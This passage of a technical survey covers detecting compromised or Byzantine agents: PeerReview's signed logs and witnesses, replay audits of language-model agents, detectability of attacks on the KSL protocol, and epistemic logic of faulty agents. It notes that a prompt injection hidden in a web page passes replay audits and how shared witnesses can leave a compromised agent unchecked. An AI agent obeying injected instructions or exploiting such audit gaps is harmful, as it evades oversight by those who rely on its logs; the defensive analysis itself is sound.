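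A milder rule allows readmission. Chandra and Toueg call a detector repentant if, whenever p comes to know that q had not crashed at step t, p's list omits q at some later step. "Know" has the same strict sense here as in the general requirement. If p suspects q, sends it a message and receives a reply, then p knows that the suspicion was a mistake, and the module has to remove q from the list.

A heartbeat-based failure detector does not help against an agent that an attacker has taken over, since the agent can send every heartbeat on time and lie in every other message. Because crash(a) stays false, the detector meets its specification without detecting that comp(a) is true. A credential that lapses when heartbeats stop does not lapse in this case either.

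### How PeerReview turns a lie into evidence

To detect false messages, the other machines must compare what a machine sent with what it should have sent. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a system that does this for networks whose machines ("nodes") belong to different owners.

Their toy protocol shows the difficulty. Each node has 10 units of storage to lend. Node B grants 8 units to one client and, during that loan, 5 units to another. Each grant is legitimate on its own, but together they exceed 10. As with the cheating coordinator in the two-phase commit protocol, the two clients have distributed knowledge that B is faulty, but neither knows it. They could compare the messages they received, but then B could deny sending one of them, and a third node couldn't tell whom to believe.

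PeerReview removes the possibility of denial with signed logs. Every node records each message it sends or receives. Log entry k has a hash, a short fingerprint that also depends on the previous entry's hash:

h_k = H(h_{k−1} ‖ s_k ‖ t_k ‖ H(c_k))

Here s_k is the entry's number, t_k its type, c_k its content, H the hash function, and ‖ joins the parts. A change to any old entry changes every later hash. The sender includes an "authenticator", a signed statement of its latest hash, with each message, and the receiver returns one with its acknowledgement. Each side then holds an authenticator that commits the other to its whole log up to that message. A node cannot invent an incoming message, because the log entry must contain the sender's authenticator.

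B might still keep two logs, one for each client, and each would look correct. PeerReview therefore assigns every node a set of witnesses, which are other nodes that audit it. Whoever receives an authenticator from B forwards it to B's witnesses. Periodically, a witness picks the oldest and newest authenticators it holds and demands all log entries between them. The entries must form a single chain that contains every hash B has signed in that range. Two separate logs cannot produce such a chain, so B's signatures prove that it tampered with its log.

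If B keeps a single log, both loans are in it, and the witness finds them by replaying the log. The witness starts a copy of B's reference implementation (the program B is supposed to run) from a recorded snapshot, feeds it the logged inputs and compares its outputs with the logged ones. The program is deterministic, so any difference proves a fault. It also serves as the specification of correct behaviour, so nobody has to write a formal one.

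Each node's detector gives one of three verdicts about every other node:

- *Exposed* means that it holds proof of misbehaviour. This verdict is permanent.
- *Suspected* means that the other node has left a challenge unanswered, such as a request for log entries or a message it should acknowledge. The verdict lapses when the node answers.
- *Trusted* covers every other case.

The proof behind an exposure consists of a log segment and a matching authenticator, and any correct node can repeat the check. A year earlier, in *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection*, Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel had pointed out that when two nodes accuse each other of having failed, correct nodes can settle the dispute from the evidence, regardless of the number of accusers. Nodes regularly fetch the evidence and unanswered challenges from one another's witnesses, so all correct nodes eventually reach a verdict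 on the same basis.

### What PeerReview guarantees

A node is "detectably faulty" if it breaks the protocol in a way that affects a correct node, directly or through a chain of messages. It is "detectably ignorant" if it never acknowledges some message from a correct node. For every correct node i, Haeberlen and colleagues guarantee the following:

- Completeness for silence: if a is detectably ignorant, then F G suspected(i,a).
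- Completeness for bad messages: if a is detectably faulty, then F G (exposed(i,b) ∨ suspected(i,b)) for some faulty node b among those whose messages carried the fault. All correct nodes end up with the same b.
- Accuracy of exposure: if a is correct, then G ¬exposed(i,a).
- Accuracy of suspicion: if a is correct, then G F ¬suspected(i,a).

The last formula is weaker than Chandra and Toueg's eventual strong accuracy, F G ¬det(p,q), because it permits i to suspect a healthy node infinitely often, provided that each suspicion ends. The completeness formula for bad messages allows nodes to expose an accomplice instead of the original culprit. In one of the paper's examples, C asks B for more storage without returning what it holds, and B agrees. If B doesn't disclose the request, no other node can expose C.

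The guarantees rest on six assumptions.

| Assumption | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Every correct node's program is deterministic | Replay gives a different result for a healthy node, and its witnesses expose it |
| A message between correct nodes eventually arrives if the sender keeps resending it | A healthy node may stay suspected forever |
| Nobody can find two inputs with the same hash | A node can rewrite its log unnoticed |
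| Each node has a signing key tied to one identity, and faulty nodes cannot forge a correct node's signature | Faulty nodes can frame a healthy one, or come back under a new name |
| Every node has access to the others' reference implementations and can start them from a snapshot | Witnesses cannot replay the log |
| Each node, taken together with its witnesses, includes at least one correct node | Some faults go undetected, but no healthy node suffers |

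PeerReview also detects misbehaviour late by design, because the misbehaviour must reach a correct node before it can be caught. There is therefore always an exposure window. Haeberlen and colleagues accept that accountability is not enough where a single fault does irreversible harm, as when a cash machine pays out money. For recoverable faults, correct nodes can refuse to communicate with any node that is suspected or exposed. The verdict amounts to revocation only when they do so, and suspected nodes can later be readmitted.

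Some misbehaviour never becomes detectable. A faulty weather station can report a light breeze as a gale, and replay will confirm that its program handled the false reading correctly. Conduct that violates a protocol's purpose but not its rules is also undetectable. If a storage network allows members to contribute no space, PeerReview cannot expose those who contribute none.

### What it costs to run

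Haeberlen and colleagues applied PeerReview to a network file server, a peer-to-peer video streaming system, and ePOST, a peer-to-peer email service. They ran audits every ten seconds and injected faults.

In ePOST, three nodes that stored copies of an object denied having it. PeerReview exposed them after their first false answer, and the network then restored the object from an archive. In the video system, when a viewer refused to forward anything, the other nodes stopped sending to it. A viewer that forwarded data only when its witnesses challenged it still received most of the stream, but had to send more traffic than an honest viewer. These trials show that the mechanism works, but they cover only a few staged faults, and the ePOST trials used recorded traffic from a past deployment. The general claim about detection depends on the proof.

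PeerReview's overhead depends on what the application does. An empty request to the file server took 1,624 microseconds on average with PeerReview and 78 without it. Creating and checking signatures accounted for almost all of the difference, which matters on a local network but hardly at all across the internet. With two witnesses per server, each server had to replay the work of two others, and throughput fell to about a third. Postponing audits to quiet periods recovered nearly all of the lost throughput during short bursts, but delayed detection. In ePOST, five witnesses per node raised average traffic from 18.0 to 80.5 kilobits per second.

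PeerReview's larger problem is scaling to many nodes. If up to 10% of nodes may be faulty, each node needs a tenth of the network as witnesses to be certain that one of them is correct. The traffic each node must send then grows with the square of the network's size, and Haeberlen and colleagues estimate a limit of about 130 ePOST nodes if each has a broadband connection of the time. The network can be larger if a small risk of missing faults is acceptable. Ten randomly chosen witnesses are all faulty with probability 0.1^10, so in a network of 10,000 nodes the chance that any node has only faulty witnesses is about one in a million. If witnesses also check a random sample of authenticators, with a one-in-a-million risk of missing any given misbehaviour, the estimated limit rises to over 10,000 nodes. Accuracy is unaffected, because having too few witnesses can cause missed faults but not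 false exposures.

### Which faults anyone could detect

PeerReview leaves some faults undetected, and a better system might conceivably catch them. Haeberlen and Kuznetsov, in *The Fault Detection Problem* (2009), show how far any detector can go in an asynchronous network where the only evidence is signed messages. They consider a set C of correct nodes that look for a fault and a set S of suspects, at least one of which is faulty, and sort all faults into four classes:

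- Non-observable: everything C could learn fits a run in which every node is correct.
- Ambiguous: C can be sure that some node is faulty, but all of S might be innocent.
- Omission: C could convict S, but only by knowing that some message was *not* sent or received.
- Commission: the messages that were sent and received are enough to convict S.

Only omission and commission faults can be detected. The proof that non-observable faults cannot be detected is the critical-pair argument from spacecraft diagnosis, applied to two runs that look the same to C.

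In an example from the paper, F and H each send D a number between 1 and 10, and D sends the sum to K. K receives 23, so at least one of the three must be faulty, but K cannot tell which. If S contains only D, the fault is therefore ambiguous. If S contains all three, it is a commission fault, and K can ask D for the signed numbers. A signed 18 from F proves that F is faulty, while a signed 5 and 7 prove that D is. If D produces nothing, D stays under suspicion.

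Haeberlen and Kuznetsov also calculate how many messages detection requires correct nodes to send, in the worst case, for each message of the original program. N is the number of nodes, and f is the largest number that may be faulty. "Agreement" means that if one correct node permanently accuses another node, all correct nodes eventually do the same.

| Fault | Without agreement | With agreement |
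|---|---|---|
| Commission | f + 2 | f + 2 |
| Omission | 3f + 4 | (N − 1)² |

With ten nodes, five of which may be faulty, the message overheads are 7 for commission faults, 19 for omission faults, and 81 for omission faults with agreement. The last figure is quadratic in the number of nodes and applies when about half the nodes or more may fail. The overheads differ because proof of a commission fault is complete in itself, and any node that receives it can act on it. A suspicion of omission no longer holds once the missing message arrives, and the correct nodes may then have to inform one another again.

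The agreement column matters most for revocation, because trust has to end at every agent that relies on the compromised one. Getting every agent to drop one that has provably lied takes no more work than detecting the lie, but getting them to drop one that has merely gone quiet can take far more. The logic of Byzantine agents treats what an honest agent may conclude without such proof as a question of belief.

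### Replay when the program makes random choices

Replay exposes a faulty node because the same program with the same inputs must produce the same outputs. A program that uses random numbers may produce different outputs on replay unless the log captures those numbers. PeerReview stores the random generator's seed, its starting value, in the snapshot so that replay generates the same sequence. The log must also record when events occurred and the order in which parallel jobs finished. For the file server, this required a 467-line change to the Linux kernel, partly because the file system chose at random where to put its data. Recording the seed makes the random choices repeatable, but a compromised node could still try many seeds and keep a convenient one.

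Language models usually choose their words by random sampling, so replaying an agent built on one raises the same problem on a larger scale. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) presents an audit layer for groups of such agents and the robots they command. Every message carries its author's signature and cites the messages it responds to, and a recorder stores them all in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. After an accident, the system removes or changes a suspect message, replays what followed and checks whether the accident still happens.

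Exact replay requires fixed model weights, seeded environments and a server that computes deterministically. Seeds alone are not enough, because a server that processes several requests at once can add numbers in a different order, and rounding then changes the result. Du and Chen therefore run replays one at a time on an otherwise idle server. An auditor controls none of these conditions when a commercial model runs behind an online service, and can at best repeat the replay many times and report a confidence interval. If PeerReview used such replays, its guarantee that no correct node is ever exposed would become a claim with an error rate.

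Du and Chen report that their method cut the error in assigning responsibility about threefold for teams of language models solving school mathematics problems. It also recovered the planted responsibility exactly on their own benchmark of accident scenarios. Both results concern blame after harm has occurred, so they give little evidence of whether other agents would notice a compromised agent in time to stop relying on it.

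Exact replay would catch an operator who secretly swapped the model or edited its output, but it can miss an attack that arrives through the agent's input. Suppose an attacker hides instructions in a web page, and an agent reads the page and obeys them. The reference model, given the same page and the same seed, obeys them too, so the witness finds no discrepancy. This case resembles the weather station with the false reading, and catching it requires checking the log against a rule about what the agent may do.

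The log must also record what the agent did. In PeerReview, each message leaves the other party with an authenticator, so if a node omits the message from its log, the log contradicts something the node signed. An AI agent that sends an email or calls an outside service often deals with a party that keeps no authenticators. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) distinguishes integrity, which means that nobody has altered the recorded entries, from completeness, which means that every event has an entry. Signatures and hash chains secure integrity but not completeness.

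Zhao constructs an example in which a firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends with an attachment. Checking this claim requires the agent's log, the authorization server's list of approvals and the mail gateway's record of deliveries, each of which has a different writer. One email was confirmed in the agent's chat interface, but the server has no approval for it. If the server's list is complete, that email disproves the claim. Someone who checked only the agent's log would have seen the confirmation and found nothing wrong.

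Other recent designs rebuild more parts of PeerReview for AI agents. *NovaFabric* (2026) seals a record of each agent session and has independent witnesses co-sign every checkpoint of the log, so that the operator cannot show different versions to different people. The witnesses attest to the log but do not rerun the agent. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) warns that an append-only log within the operator's trust domain still requires everyone else to trust the operator. If the firm that runs the agents also runs all their witnesses, one intruder in that firm may be enough to leave a compromised agent without a correct witness, which would violate PeerReview's sixth assumption.

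## The KSL protocol: which groups of agents can know that an attack has happened

PeerReview adds logs and witnesses to a system so that a lie leaves evidence. Most security protocols, the fixed exchanges of messages by which two parties prove who they are or agree on a key, have neither. After an attack, the parties have only the values their own programs happened to store, and whether those values reveal the attack depends on which parties compare them. Boureanu, Cohen and Lomuscio (2010), in *Model checking detectability of attacks in multiagent systems*, use a model checker to test this. Their motive is that protocols with known attacks, including Kerberos, often stay in use because replacing them costs too much, so it helps to know which attacks somebody could at least notice.

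### Sessions as agents

In the model, an agent is one session of the protocol, run by one principal (a person or machine, such as alice or bob) in one role. If bob answers two login requests at once, the model contains two agents for bob. An agent's local state holds the values it has sent and received and a counter for its current step. The distributed knowledge D_G of a group G is what its agents would know if they pooled their local states. A group might be all of bob's sessions, only those in which he plays a certain role, or sessions of alice and bob together.

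The opponent is a Dolev–Yao intruder, which Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao described in 1983. Every message between honest parties passes through the intruder, who can read, block, alter or redirect it, or insert new messages. Encryption is treated as a black box, so the intruder cannot read or create a ciphertext without the key. *The Logic of Authentication Protocols* calls this adversary much stronger than the ones usually assumed for secure distributed computation. In some runs the intruder is also an insider who knows a corrupt principal's private key from the start.

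An attack is a run that violates one of the protocol's goals. The goal here is authentication:

auth@N(i,Ξ) = i.Step ≥ N → ⋁_{j≠i} agree(i,j,Ξ)

Once agent i has completed N steps, some other agent j must hold the same values as i for every variable in the set Ξ, which always includes the names of the two partners. Γ stands for all the goals under study, so ¬Γ means at least one of them has failed.

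### Six formulas

Let β describe a bad state, in the simplest case ¬Γ. Boureanu and colleagues define six properties of β for a group G:

| Property | Formula | Intended reading |
|---|---|---|
| Instantly detectable | AG(β → D_G β) | G knows β whenever β holds |
| Eventually detectable | AG(β → AF D_G β) | G will come to know β on every path |
| Possibly detectable | AG(β → EF D_G β) | G will come to know β on some path |
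| Instantly undetectable | AG(β → ¬D_G β) | G does not know β when β holds |
| Possibly undetectable | AG(β → ¬AF D_G β) | On some path G never comes to know β |
| Forever undetectable | AG(β → ¬EF D_G β) | G never comes to know β on any path |

Eventual detectability is the completeness requirement for a detector that waits until it knows an attack has happened, applied to a group of agents instead of a single monitor. Diagnosability is the same requirement for faults in a machine.

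Since new members only add information to a group, an attack that is eventually detectable by bob's sessions is also eventually detectable by alice's and bob's together. Undetectability carries over from larger groups to smaller ones, so an attack that alice's and bob's sessions cannot detect together is also undetectable by bob's alone. (The 2010 paper reverses this second implication. Boureanu's thesis extending that paper, *Model Checking Security Protocols* (2011), corrects the error.) An attacker would want the attack to be undetectable by the largest possible group, because it then stays undetectable whatever the honest parties later tell one another.

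The three undetectability formulas are equivalent, although Boureanu and colleagues rank them from weak to strong. Suppose β is instantly undetectable, so that no reachable state satisfies both β and D_G β. Since D_G β implies β, no reachable state satisfies D_G β. G can then never know β on any path, which is what "forever undetectable" means. The negations of the detectability formulas express the distinctions they intended, which concern whether *some* attack goes undetected by the group. EF(β ∧ ¬AF D_G β), for instance, means that an attack can happen after which G may never learn of it. The undetectability results below make sense only on this reading.

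### Culprits, preparations and what the attacker knows

A group that knows of an attack may still not know whom to stop trusting. Culprit detectability therefore puts ¬Γ ∧ corrupt(v) in place of β, where corrupt(v) means that the intruder began the run with v's private key. The version with "possibly" is:

AG(¬Γ ∧ corrupt(v) → EF D_G(¬Γ ∧ corrupt(v)))

In terms of the general requirement, corrupt(v) is one kind of comp(v). The formula is still much weaker than completeness because it applies only once an attack has succeeded, so a corrupt principal who has not yet done anything can go unnoticed without violating the formula.

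Launch detectability asks for a warning before the attack succeeds. It uses pre-goals, which are parts of a goal that should already hold at an earlier step. If alice and bob should share two values at the end, they should share the first as soon as both have it. A program can derive pre-goals mechanically by taking each earlier step and the variables set by then. With Γ′ for the pre-goals, the formula is:

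A(Γ W D_G ¬Γ′)

On every path, the goals hold at least until G knows that a pre-goal has failed. The paper's definition of W requires the goals to hold at that step too, so the warning comes strictly before any goal fails. The formula requires nothing after the first warning, so the agents are protected only if they act on that warning. Boureanu and colleagues suggest that the agents in G abort as soon as D_G ¬Γ′ holds.

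They also ask whether the attacker can tell when an attack is detectable. If G′ is the hostile group, the formula is AG(D_G ¬Γ → D_{G′} D_G ¬Γ). This matters for deterrence, because an attacker who always knows when an attack has been noticed can prepare for retaliation and may be more willing to attack. An attacker who is never sure has to allow for retaliation after every attempt.

### KSL and the Hwang attack

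KSL is named after Kehne, Schönwälder and Langendörfer, who published it in 1992 as an improvement on Kerberos. Syverson's *On Key Distribution Protocols for Repeated Authentication* describes it as a way for two parties to authenticate each other repeatedly using a ticket. The protocol is vulnerable to the attacks described below even though, as Syverson also notes, its designers proved it sound in BAN logic, an early logic of belief for protocols.

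KSL has two levels. In the first, a trusted server gives alice and bob a fresh session key Kab, and bob issues alice a ticket. The ticket contains a timestamp Tb, alice's name and Kab, all encrypted with a key Kbb that only bob knows. In the second, alice can use the ticket to authenticate again without the server until the ticket expires. This level takes three messages. In these messages, {x}K means x encrypted with key K, and Ma and Mb are nonces, which are random numbers used only once.

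| Message | Direction | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | alice to bob | Ma, ticket |
| 2 | bob to alice | Mb, {Ma}Kab |
| 3 | alice to bob | {Mb}Kab |

Each side challenges the other to encrypt a new number (a nonce) with Kab. The goal, auth@3 for {Ma, Mb}, is that when one of bob's sessions has finished, at least one of alice's sessions holds the same two nonces.

In 1995 Tzonelih Hwang and co-authors published an attack on a similar protocol, which also works on KSL according to the *KSL* entry in the Security Protocols Open Repository. The intruder has copied a ticket from an earlier exchange between alice and bob but does not know Kab, so the intruder uses bob to do the encrypting.

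| Step | Bob's session | Direction | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | i | intruder to bob | Ma, ticket |
| 2 | i | bob to intruder | Mb, {Ma}Kab |
| 3 | ii | intruder to bob | Mb, ticket |
| 4 | ii | bob to intruder | Mb′, {Mb}Kab |
| 5 | i | intruder to bob | {Mb}Kab |

At step 2 bob challenges the supposed alice to encrypt Mb. The intruder opens another session, sends Mb back to bob as if it were alice's own challenge, and receives the answer. Session i then finishes, and bob believes he has been talking to alice.

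At step 5, bob cannot detect the attack by comparing his two sessions, even though both run on his own machine. His stored values would be the same in a run where alice herself opened session i and sent its last message, and the intruder only copied Mb and used it to open session ii. In that run, none of bob's sessions has finished wrongly, because session i is genuine and session ii is still waiting for its last message. So bob does not know that authentication has failed, and the attack is not instantly detectable.

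If session ii also finishes, bob can tell that it failed. The nonce it received should have been a fresh number from alice, but it is identical to one that bob generated in session i. No session of alice's can have produced it, so session ii has failed in every run that fits bob's information. That failure is enough to make ¬Γ true, and Boureanu and colleagues conclude that the attack is eventually detectable by bob. However, he may still be unable to tell whether session i, the one in which he was deceived about alice, was genuine. A cautious bob would discard the ticket and everything that depended on it.

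The result also depends on a strong fairness assumption, that every agent eventually completes all its steps. Session ii completes only when bob receives {Mb′}Kab, which the intruder cannot compute and does not need, since session ii has already served the intruder's purpose. If the intruder stops there, bob never learns of the attack. Reliable message delivery would not help, because nobody has sent {Mb′}Kab.

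Launch detectability holds without such help. When Mb arrives at step 3, two messages before the attack succeeds, bob can see that somebody has replayed one of his own nonces. In Boureanu's thesis, the check is whether two of bob's sessions ag and ag′ satisfy ag.Mb = ag′.Ma, so an ordinary program can run it without a logic of knowledge. (The 2010 paper misprints the second variable.) If all of bob's sessions abort, as the paper suggests, the intruder can easily cut alice off by replaying the nonce from one of her genuine sessions. To stop Hwang's attack, bob only needs to refuse to answer in session ii, because the intruder then never receives {Mb}Kab.

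### The Lowe attack

Gavin Lowe found an attack on KSL that leaves no such mark in bob's sessions. It requires a looser reading of the protocol, in which a principal may start the second level once a ticket exists, before the first level is complete. The intruder opens a first-level session with bob in alice's name and passes bob's nonce on to alice in bob's name. Alice and bob now each expect a key from the server, and the intruder uses a single server reply to satisfy both. Each then issues a ticket, and both tickets contain the same key Kab.

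The intruder then begins as before, by sending bob his own ticket and receiving the challenge Mb. Posing as bob, the intruder sends Mb to alice with *her* ticket. She encrypts Mb with Kab, and the intruder forwards the answer to bob. Bob now has one finished session with ordinary-looking nonces. The replayed number is stored in one of alice's sessions, which bob's sessions cannot access, so bob may never learn of the attack on his own.

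Alice and bob together detect Lowe's attack instantly. Boureanu and colleagues call this deduction trivial. Authentication is a comparison between the variables of honest sessions, so a group that contains all those sessions can always tell whether it holds, whatever the attack. We therefore learn little about Lowe's attack in particular from the result for the full group. It shows that the honest parties jointly hold the information needed to detect an attack, and the interesting cases are the groups that are missing part of it.

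On this looser reading, whenever bob does not know that authentication has failed, the intruder also knows that bob does not know. Hwang's attack is still available too, so an intruder with this knowledge can choose the attack that bob can't notice over the one he might.

Both attacks work because {Mb}Kab looks the same regardless of who made it or why. Lowe's own repair, as given in the Security Protocols Open Repository, puts names inside the encrypted replies. Bob answers a challenge with {Ma, bob}Kab and expects {alice, Mb}Kab in return, so his own answer from another session can no longer pass as Alice's.

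### What the model checker found

Boureanu and colleagues automated the analysis. Their compiler, PD2IS, translates a standard description of a protocol into a model and generates the detectability formulas for each relevant group. MCMAS, a model checker for multi-agent systems (Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi, 2009), then tests the formulas. For their experiments, the researchers took known protocols from the Security Protocols Open Repository, considered scenarios of up to four sessions, and kept those in which an attack was possible.

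The published results cover four protocols. The Needham–Schroeder public-key protocol (NSPK) uses public keys to authenticate two parties. Lowe (1995) showed in *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol* that an intruder can use it to impersonate another agent. In Wide Mouthed Frog (WMF), a server passes a key from one party to the other. Andrew Secure RPC (A. S-RPC) renews a key that two parties already share. A number after a principal's name identifies one session, a name alone covers all of that principal's sessions, and "none" means no formula of that kind held.

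| Protocol | Group | Detectable | Undetectable | Launch | Culprit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSPK | alice | none | possibly | no | possibly |
| | bob 1 | none | forever | no | no |
| | alice 1, bob | eventually | possibly | yes | eventually |
| | alice, bob | eventually | possibly | yes | eventually |
| WMF | alice | none | forever | n/a | n/a |
| | bob | none | forever | n/a | n/a |
| | alice, bob | eventually | instantly | n/a | n/a |
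| | server, bob | eventually | possibly | yes | eventually |
| A. S-RPC | alice | instantly | none | no | n/a |
| | alice 2 | none | possibly | n/a | n/a |
| | bob | none | forever | no | n/a |
| | alice 2, bob 2 | instantly | none | yes | n/a |
| KSL | alice | none | forever | no | n/a |
| | alice 1 | none | forever | no | n/a |
| | bob | none | possibly | yes | n/a |
| | alice 1, bob | eventually | instantly | yes | n/a |
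| | alice 2, bob | none | possibly | yes | n/a |
| | alice, bob | eventually | none | yes | n/a |

The KSL rows use the stricter reading of the protocol, which excludes Lowe's attack. In three of the four protocols, no principal can detect the attack alone, but in all four, some group of two principals can. Detection also depends on which sessions the group contains. In KSL, bob's sessions can detect the attack when combined with alice's session 1, but not with her session 2.

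The NSPK rows also show how a group can identify a culprit. In Lowe's attack on that protocol, alice opens a session with a corrupt insider, who reuses her messages to impersonate her to bob. Bob sees a normal session with alice. Pooling the sessions reveals that bob's nonce also appeared in alice's session with the insider, which points to the insider.

The table's individual cells warrant less confidence than its overall pattern. Boureanu and colleagues argue that bob alone eventually detects the Hwang attack on fair runs, but the table lists "none" for him. Including unfair runs would explain why "eventually" fails, but not by itself why "possibly" fails too. Since alice's and bob's sessions together determine whether authentication holds, their joint entries for NSPK and KSL should also be "instantly". These discrepancies may arise because the machine-generated formulas differ from those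 in the definitions. The examples in Boureanu's thesis wrap the goal in an additional AG, which changes what counts as an attack.

MCMAS was fast enough for a model of this size. For NSPK with four agents, which has roughly a thousand reachable states, it checked 218 specifications in about 21 seconds on a laptop-class processor of the time (the thesis gives 27 seconds).

### What the results assume

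Boureanu and colleagues leave to further work the messages a group would use to pool its information. This is a small problem for bob's own sessions, which can share memory on one machine, but a serious one for alice and bob, because the intruder controls the network between them and can block the comparison. They also cannot rely on Kab to protect it, because anyone who holds a copy of the ticket can send bob an arbitrary text M as a challenge and receive {M}Kab. The intruder could therefore forge alice's half of the conversation. Alice and bob would need another channel, or keys that the attack has not affected.

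The model also assumes that at most one principal is corrupt, from the first step of the run, and that honest agents do not know in advance which one. It therefore excludes a principal whom the intruder takes over partway through the run, and two corrupt principals who cover for each other. In both attacks on KSL, no principal is corrupt. The intruder never holds a principal's keys, so revocation should apply to a ticket or a session key. Withdrawing trust from alice would punish the victim of an impersonation.

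The bound on sessions limits the positive results more than the short running times suggest. Suppose alice opens two second-level sessions with bob at once, and the intruder swaps bob's two challenges on their way to her. The challenges are unencrypted, so she does not notice the swap. She encrypts both, and the intruder delivers each answer to the session waiting for it. All four agents finish, but neither of alice's sessions holds the same pair of nonces as either of bob's. By the paper's definition, authentication has failed in both of bob's sessions. His check for replayed nonces does not fire, and he can never detect the failure from what he has stored, even on fair runs. Neither eventual nor launch detectability by bob can therefore hold in a model with these four agents, although the harm is slight because bob is in fact communicating with alice.

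Removing the bound on sessions is difficult because even secrecy is undecidable when their number is unlimited. *Verifying Security Properties in Unbounded Multiagent Systems*, by Boureanu, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2016), gives conditions under which checking a few finite models is enough to determine whether a property holds for any number of sessions. They tried the method on NSPK and A. S-RPC, mainly for authentication and key agreement.

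Whether an attack is detectable depends on what the agents remember. In the model, they keep the values of their variables and the current step, but no record of when each message arrived or in what order across sessions. Real software that logged more might detect attacks that the model classes as undetectable. The positive results would still hold, because extra memory never removes knowledge. The results also depend on whether the models represent protocols faithfully. Boureanu's thesis proves that the models match an established formalism for properties of single runs, but knowledge depends on comparing runs. Her 2015 slides, *Multiagent System-based Verification of Security and Privacy*, still listed soundness for properties of states, such as privacy, as something to be proved.

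In *Automatically Detecting Compromised Secrets*, Milner, Cremers and colleagues (2017) later designed protocols that detect the compromise of a key or password without false positives, so a system can revoke the secret or shut down a service without human intervention. Their threat model included cloned devices and agents that an attacker controls only temporarily. As one example, they improved Cloudflare's Keyless SSL and formally verified that the new version makes the compromise of a key detectable.

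## Byzantine agents: what an honest agent can believe about the others

The analysis of KSL assumes that an honest session's stored values record what happened to it. That assumption fails for a compromised agent, because whoever controls the agent may have altered its memory. Distributed systems researchers call an agent Byzantine if its faults are unrestricted, so it may lie, stay silent or tell different agents different things. In 2019 Roman Kuznets and co-authors at TU Wien worked out what agents can know when some of them may be Byzantine. *A Sufficient Condition for Gaining Belief in Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Distributed Systems* (Schlögl and Schmid, 2023) restates the main result, which is that an agent can sometimes establish that another agent is faulty but can never reliably establish that another is correct.

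*Causality and Epistemic Reasoning in Byzantine Multi-Agent Systems* (Kuznets, Prosperi and colleagues, 2019) describes the underlying model. Agents have no clock, and the network may lose, delay or reorder messages. An "environment" schedules everything that happens and can make at most f of the n agents faulty. A faulty agent may act against its protocol, perceive events that never took place, and remember actions it never performed. Each agent's local history records everything it has perceived and done, but does not distinguish genuine entries from false ones. The proposition correct_i is true if agent i has had no fault so far, and faulty_i is its negation.

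### The brain in a vat

In a well-known thought experiment, a brain kept alive in a vat receives artificial signals that it cannot tell from real experience. *Communication Modalities* (Kuznets, 2024) explains how the same argument applies to agents. Suppose agent i's history contains an order from agent j and i's reply to it.

1. In the actual run, j sent the order, i replied, and every agent is healthy.
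2. In a second possible run, j sent nothing and i did nothing. The environment planted a false perception of the order in i's history, followed by a false memory of the reply.
3. The history is the same in both runs, so i cannot tell which one it is in.
4. Agent i knows only what is true in every run that fits its history. In the second run there was no order and i is faulty. So even in the actual run, i does not know that j sent the order, or that i itself is correct.

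The same construction works for any history, so no agent ever knows that any event took place. Schlögl, Schmid and Kuznets (2020), in *The Persistence of False Memory*, prove that the second run remains possible even if all agents share a perfectly synchronised clock and every message arrives before the next tick.

A simpler second run is usually enough to show that i cannot know that *another* agent j is correct. In this run, the environment makes j faulty without causing it to do anything wrong, so no agent's history records the fault. The construction fails only if the second run would contain more than f faulty agents.

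An agent's history can, by contrast, prove that the agent is faulty. Suppose i's history contains an action that i's protocol did not permit at that point. Either i performed the action or its memory of the action is false, and both are faults. Agent i is therefore faulty in every run that fits its history, so it *knows* that it is faulty.

### Belief and hope

An agent that acted only on what it knew could never respond to an event. Kuznets's solution, which goes back to work by Yoram Moses and Yoav Shoham, is to let i disregard the runs in which i itself is faulty:

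B_i φ = K_i(correct_i → φ)

Agent i believes φ if φ holds in every run that fits i's history and in which i is correct. This excludes runs in which i is faulty and its history is fabricated, so an agent that has received an order can believe that somebody sent it. A correct agent's beliefs are always true, because the actual run is one of those it considers. A faulty agent's beliefs may be false, but it need not follow its protocol whatever it believes.

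Under this definition, B_i correct_i is always true, since it means only that i is correct if i is correct, so an agent's belief that it is correct is no evidence that it is. An agent that knows it is faulty believes every statement, because it considers no run possible in which it is correct. A program that acts on beliefs should therefore check its own history for faults first.

Messages need another operator because the sender may be lying. A correct agent j sends the message φ only if it believes φ, while a faulty j may send it for any reason or none. Kuznets combines the two cases in an operator called hope, which gives exactly the information that a message φ from j carries:

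H_j φ = correct_j → B_j φ

If j is faulty, H_j φ is true for every φ, including a contradiction, ⊥. If j is correct, H_j ⊥ is false, so H_j ⊥ is another way of writing "j is faulty".

Suppose that j reports to i that k is faulty. Schlögl and Schmid prove that i may then conclude B_i H_j faulty_k, but not B_i faulty_k. If i is correct, then at least one of j and k is faulty, but i cannot tell which from this report alone.

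The lemma applies only to facts that stay true once they become true, because a message may arrive arbitrarily late. The fact faulty_k meets this condition, so an accusation that is true when sent is still true when it arrives. The fact correct_k does not, because k may fail while a message vouching for it is in transit.

### How many accusers are enough

Schlögl and Schmid give two ways for i to reach the belief that k is faulty. The first is direct observation, where i receives a message from k that k's protocol would not send in any circumstances. For example, k might contradict its earlier report about its own history. A message that is false in the current run does not count if a correct k could have sent it in some other run. Direct observation also depends on knowing who sent the message. Rincon Galeana and Schmid (2023), in *Network Abstractions for Characterizing Communication Requirements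 in Asynchronous Distributed Systems*, ensure this by assuming a separate link between each pair of processes, so that no Byzantine process can impersonate another.

The second way is notification by others. If k reports that it is faulty, one message is enough, because a correct k would never send it. Other reports may pass through several agents. For example, b may tell c that d is faulty, and c may then tell a. Schlögl and Schmid call the sequence (c, b) a hope chain. One faulty agent anywhere in a chain can fabricate the report, so agent a needs several chains.

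Let F be the set of agents that i already believes to be faulty, and |F| their number. The theorem is that i may believe φ if i has received φ through

more than f − |F| hope chains

that contain no agent from F and have no agent in common with one another. The proof is a counting argument. If i is correct, at most f − |F| agents outside F are faulty, and each of them can corrupt only one of the chains. At least one chain therefore consists entirely of correct agents, so φ is true. When i has not yet identified anybody as faulty, it needs f + 1 separate accusers.

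The theorem assumes that the bound f holds and that i knows it. It also assumes that agents know one another's protocols and that a correct agent receives a message from j only if j sent it. It does not require messages to arrive. Lost messages can prevent i from reaching a belief but cannot make a correct i believe something false.

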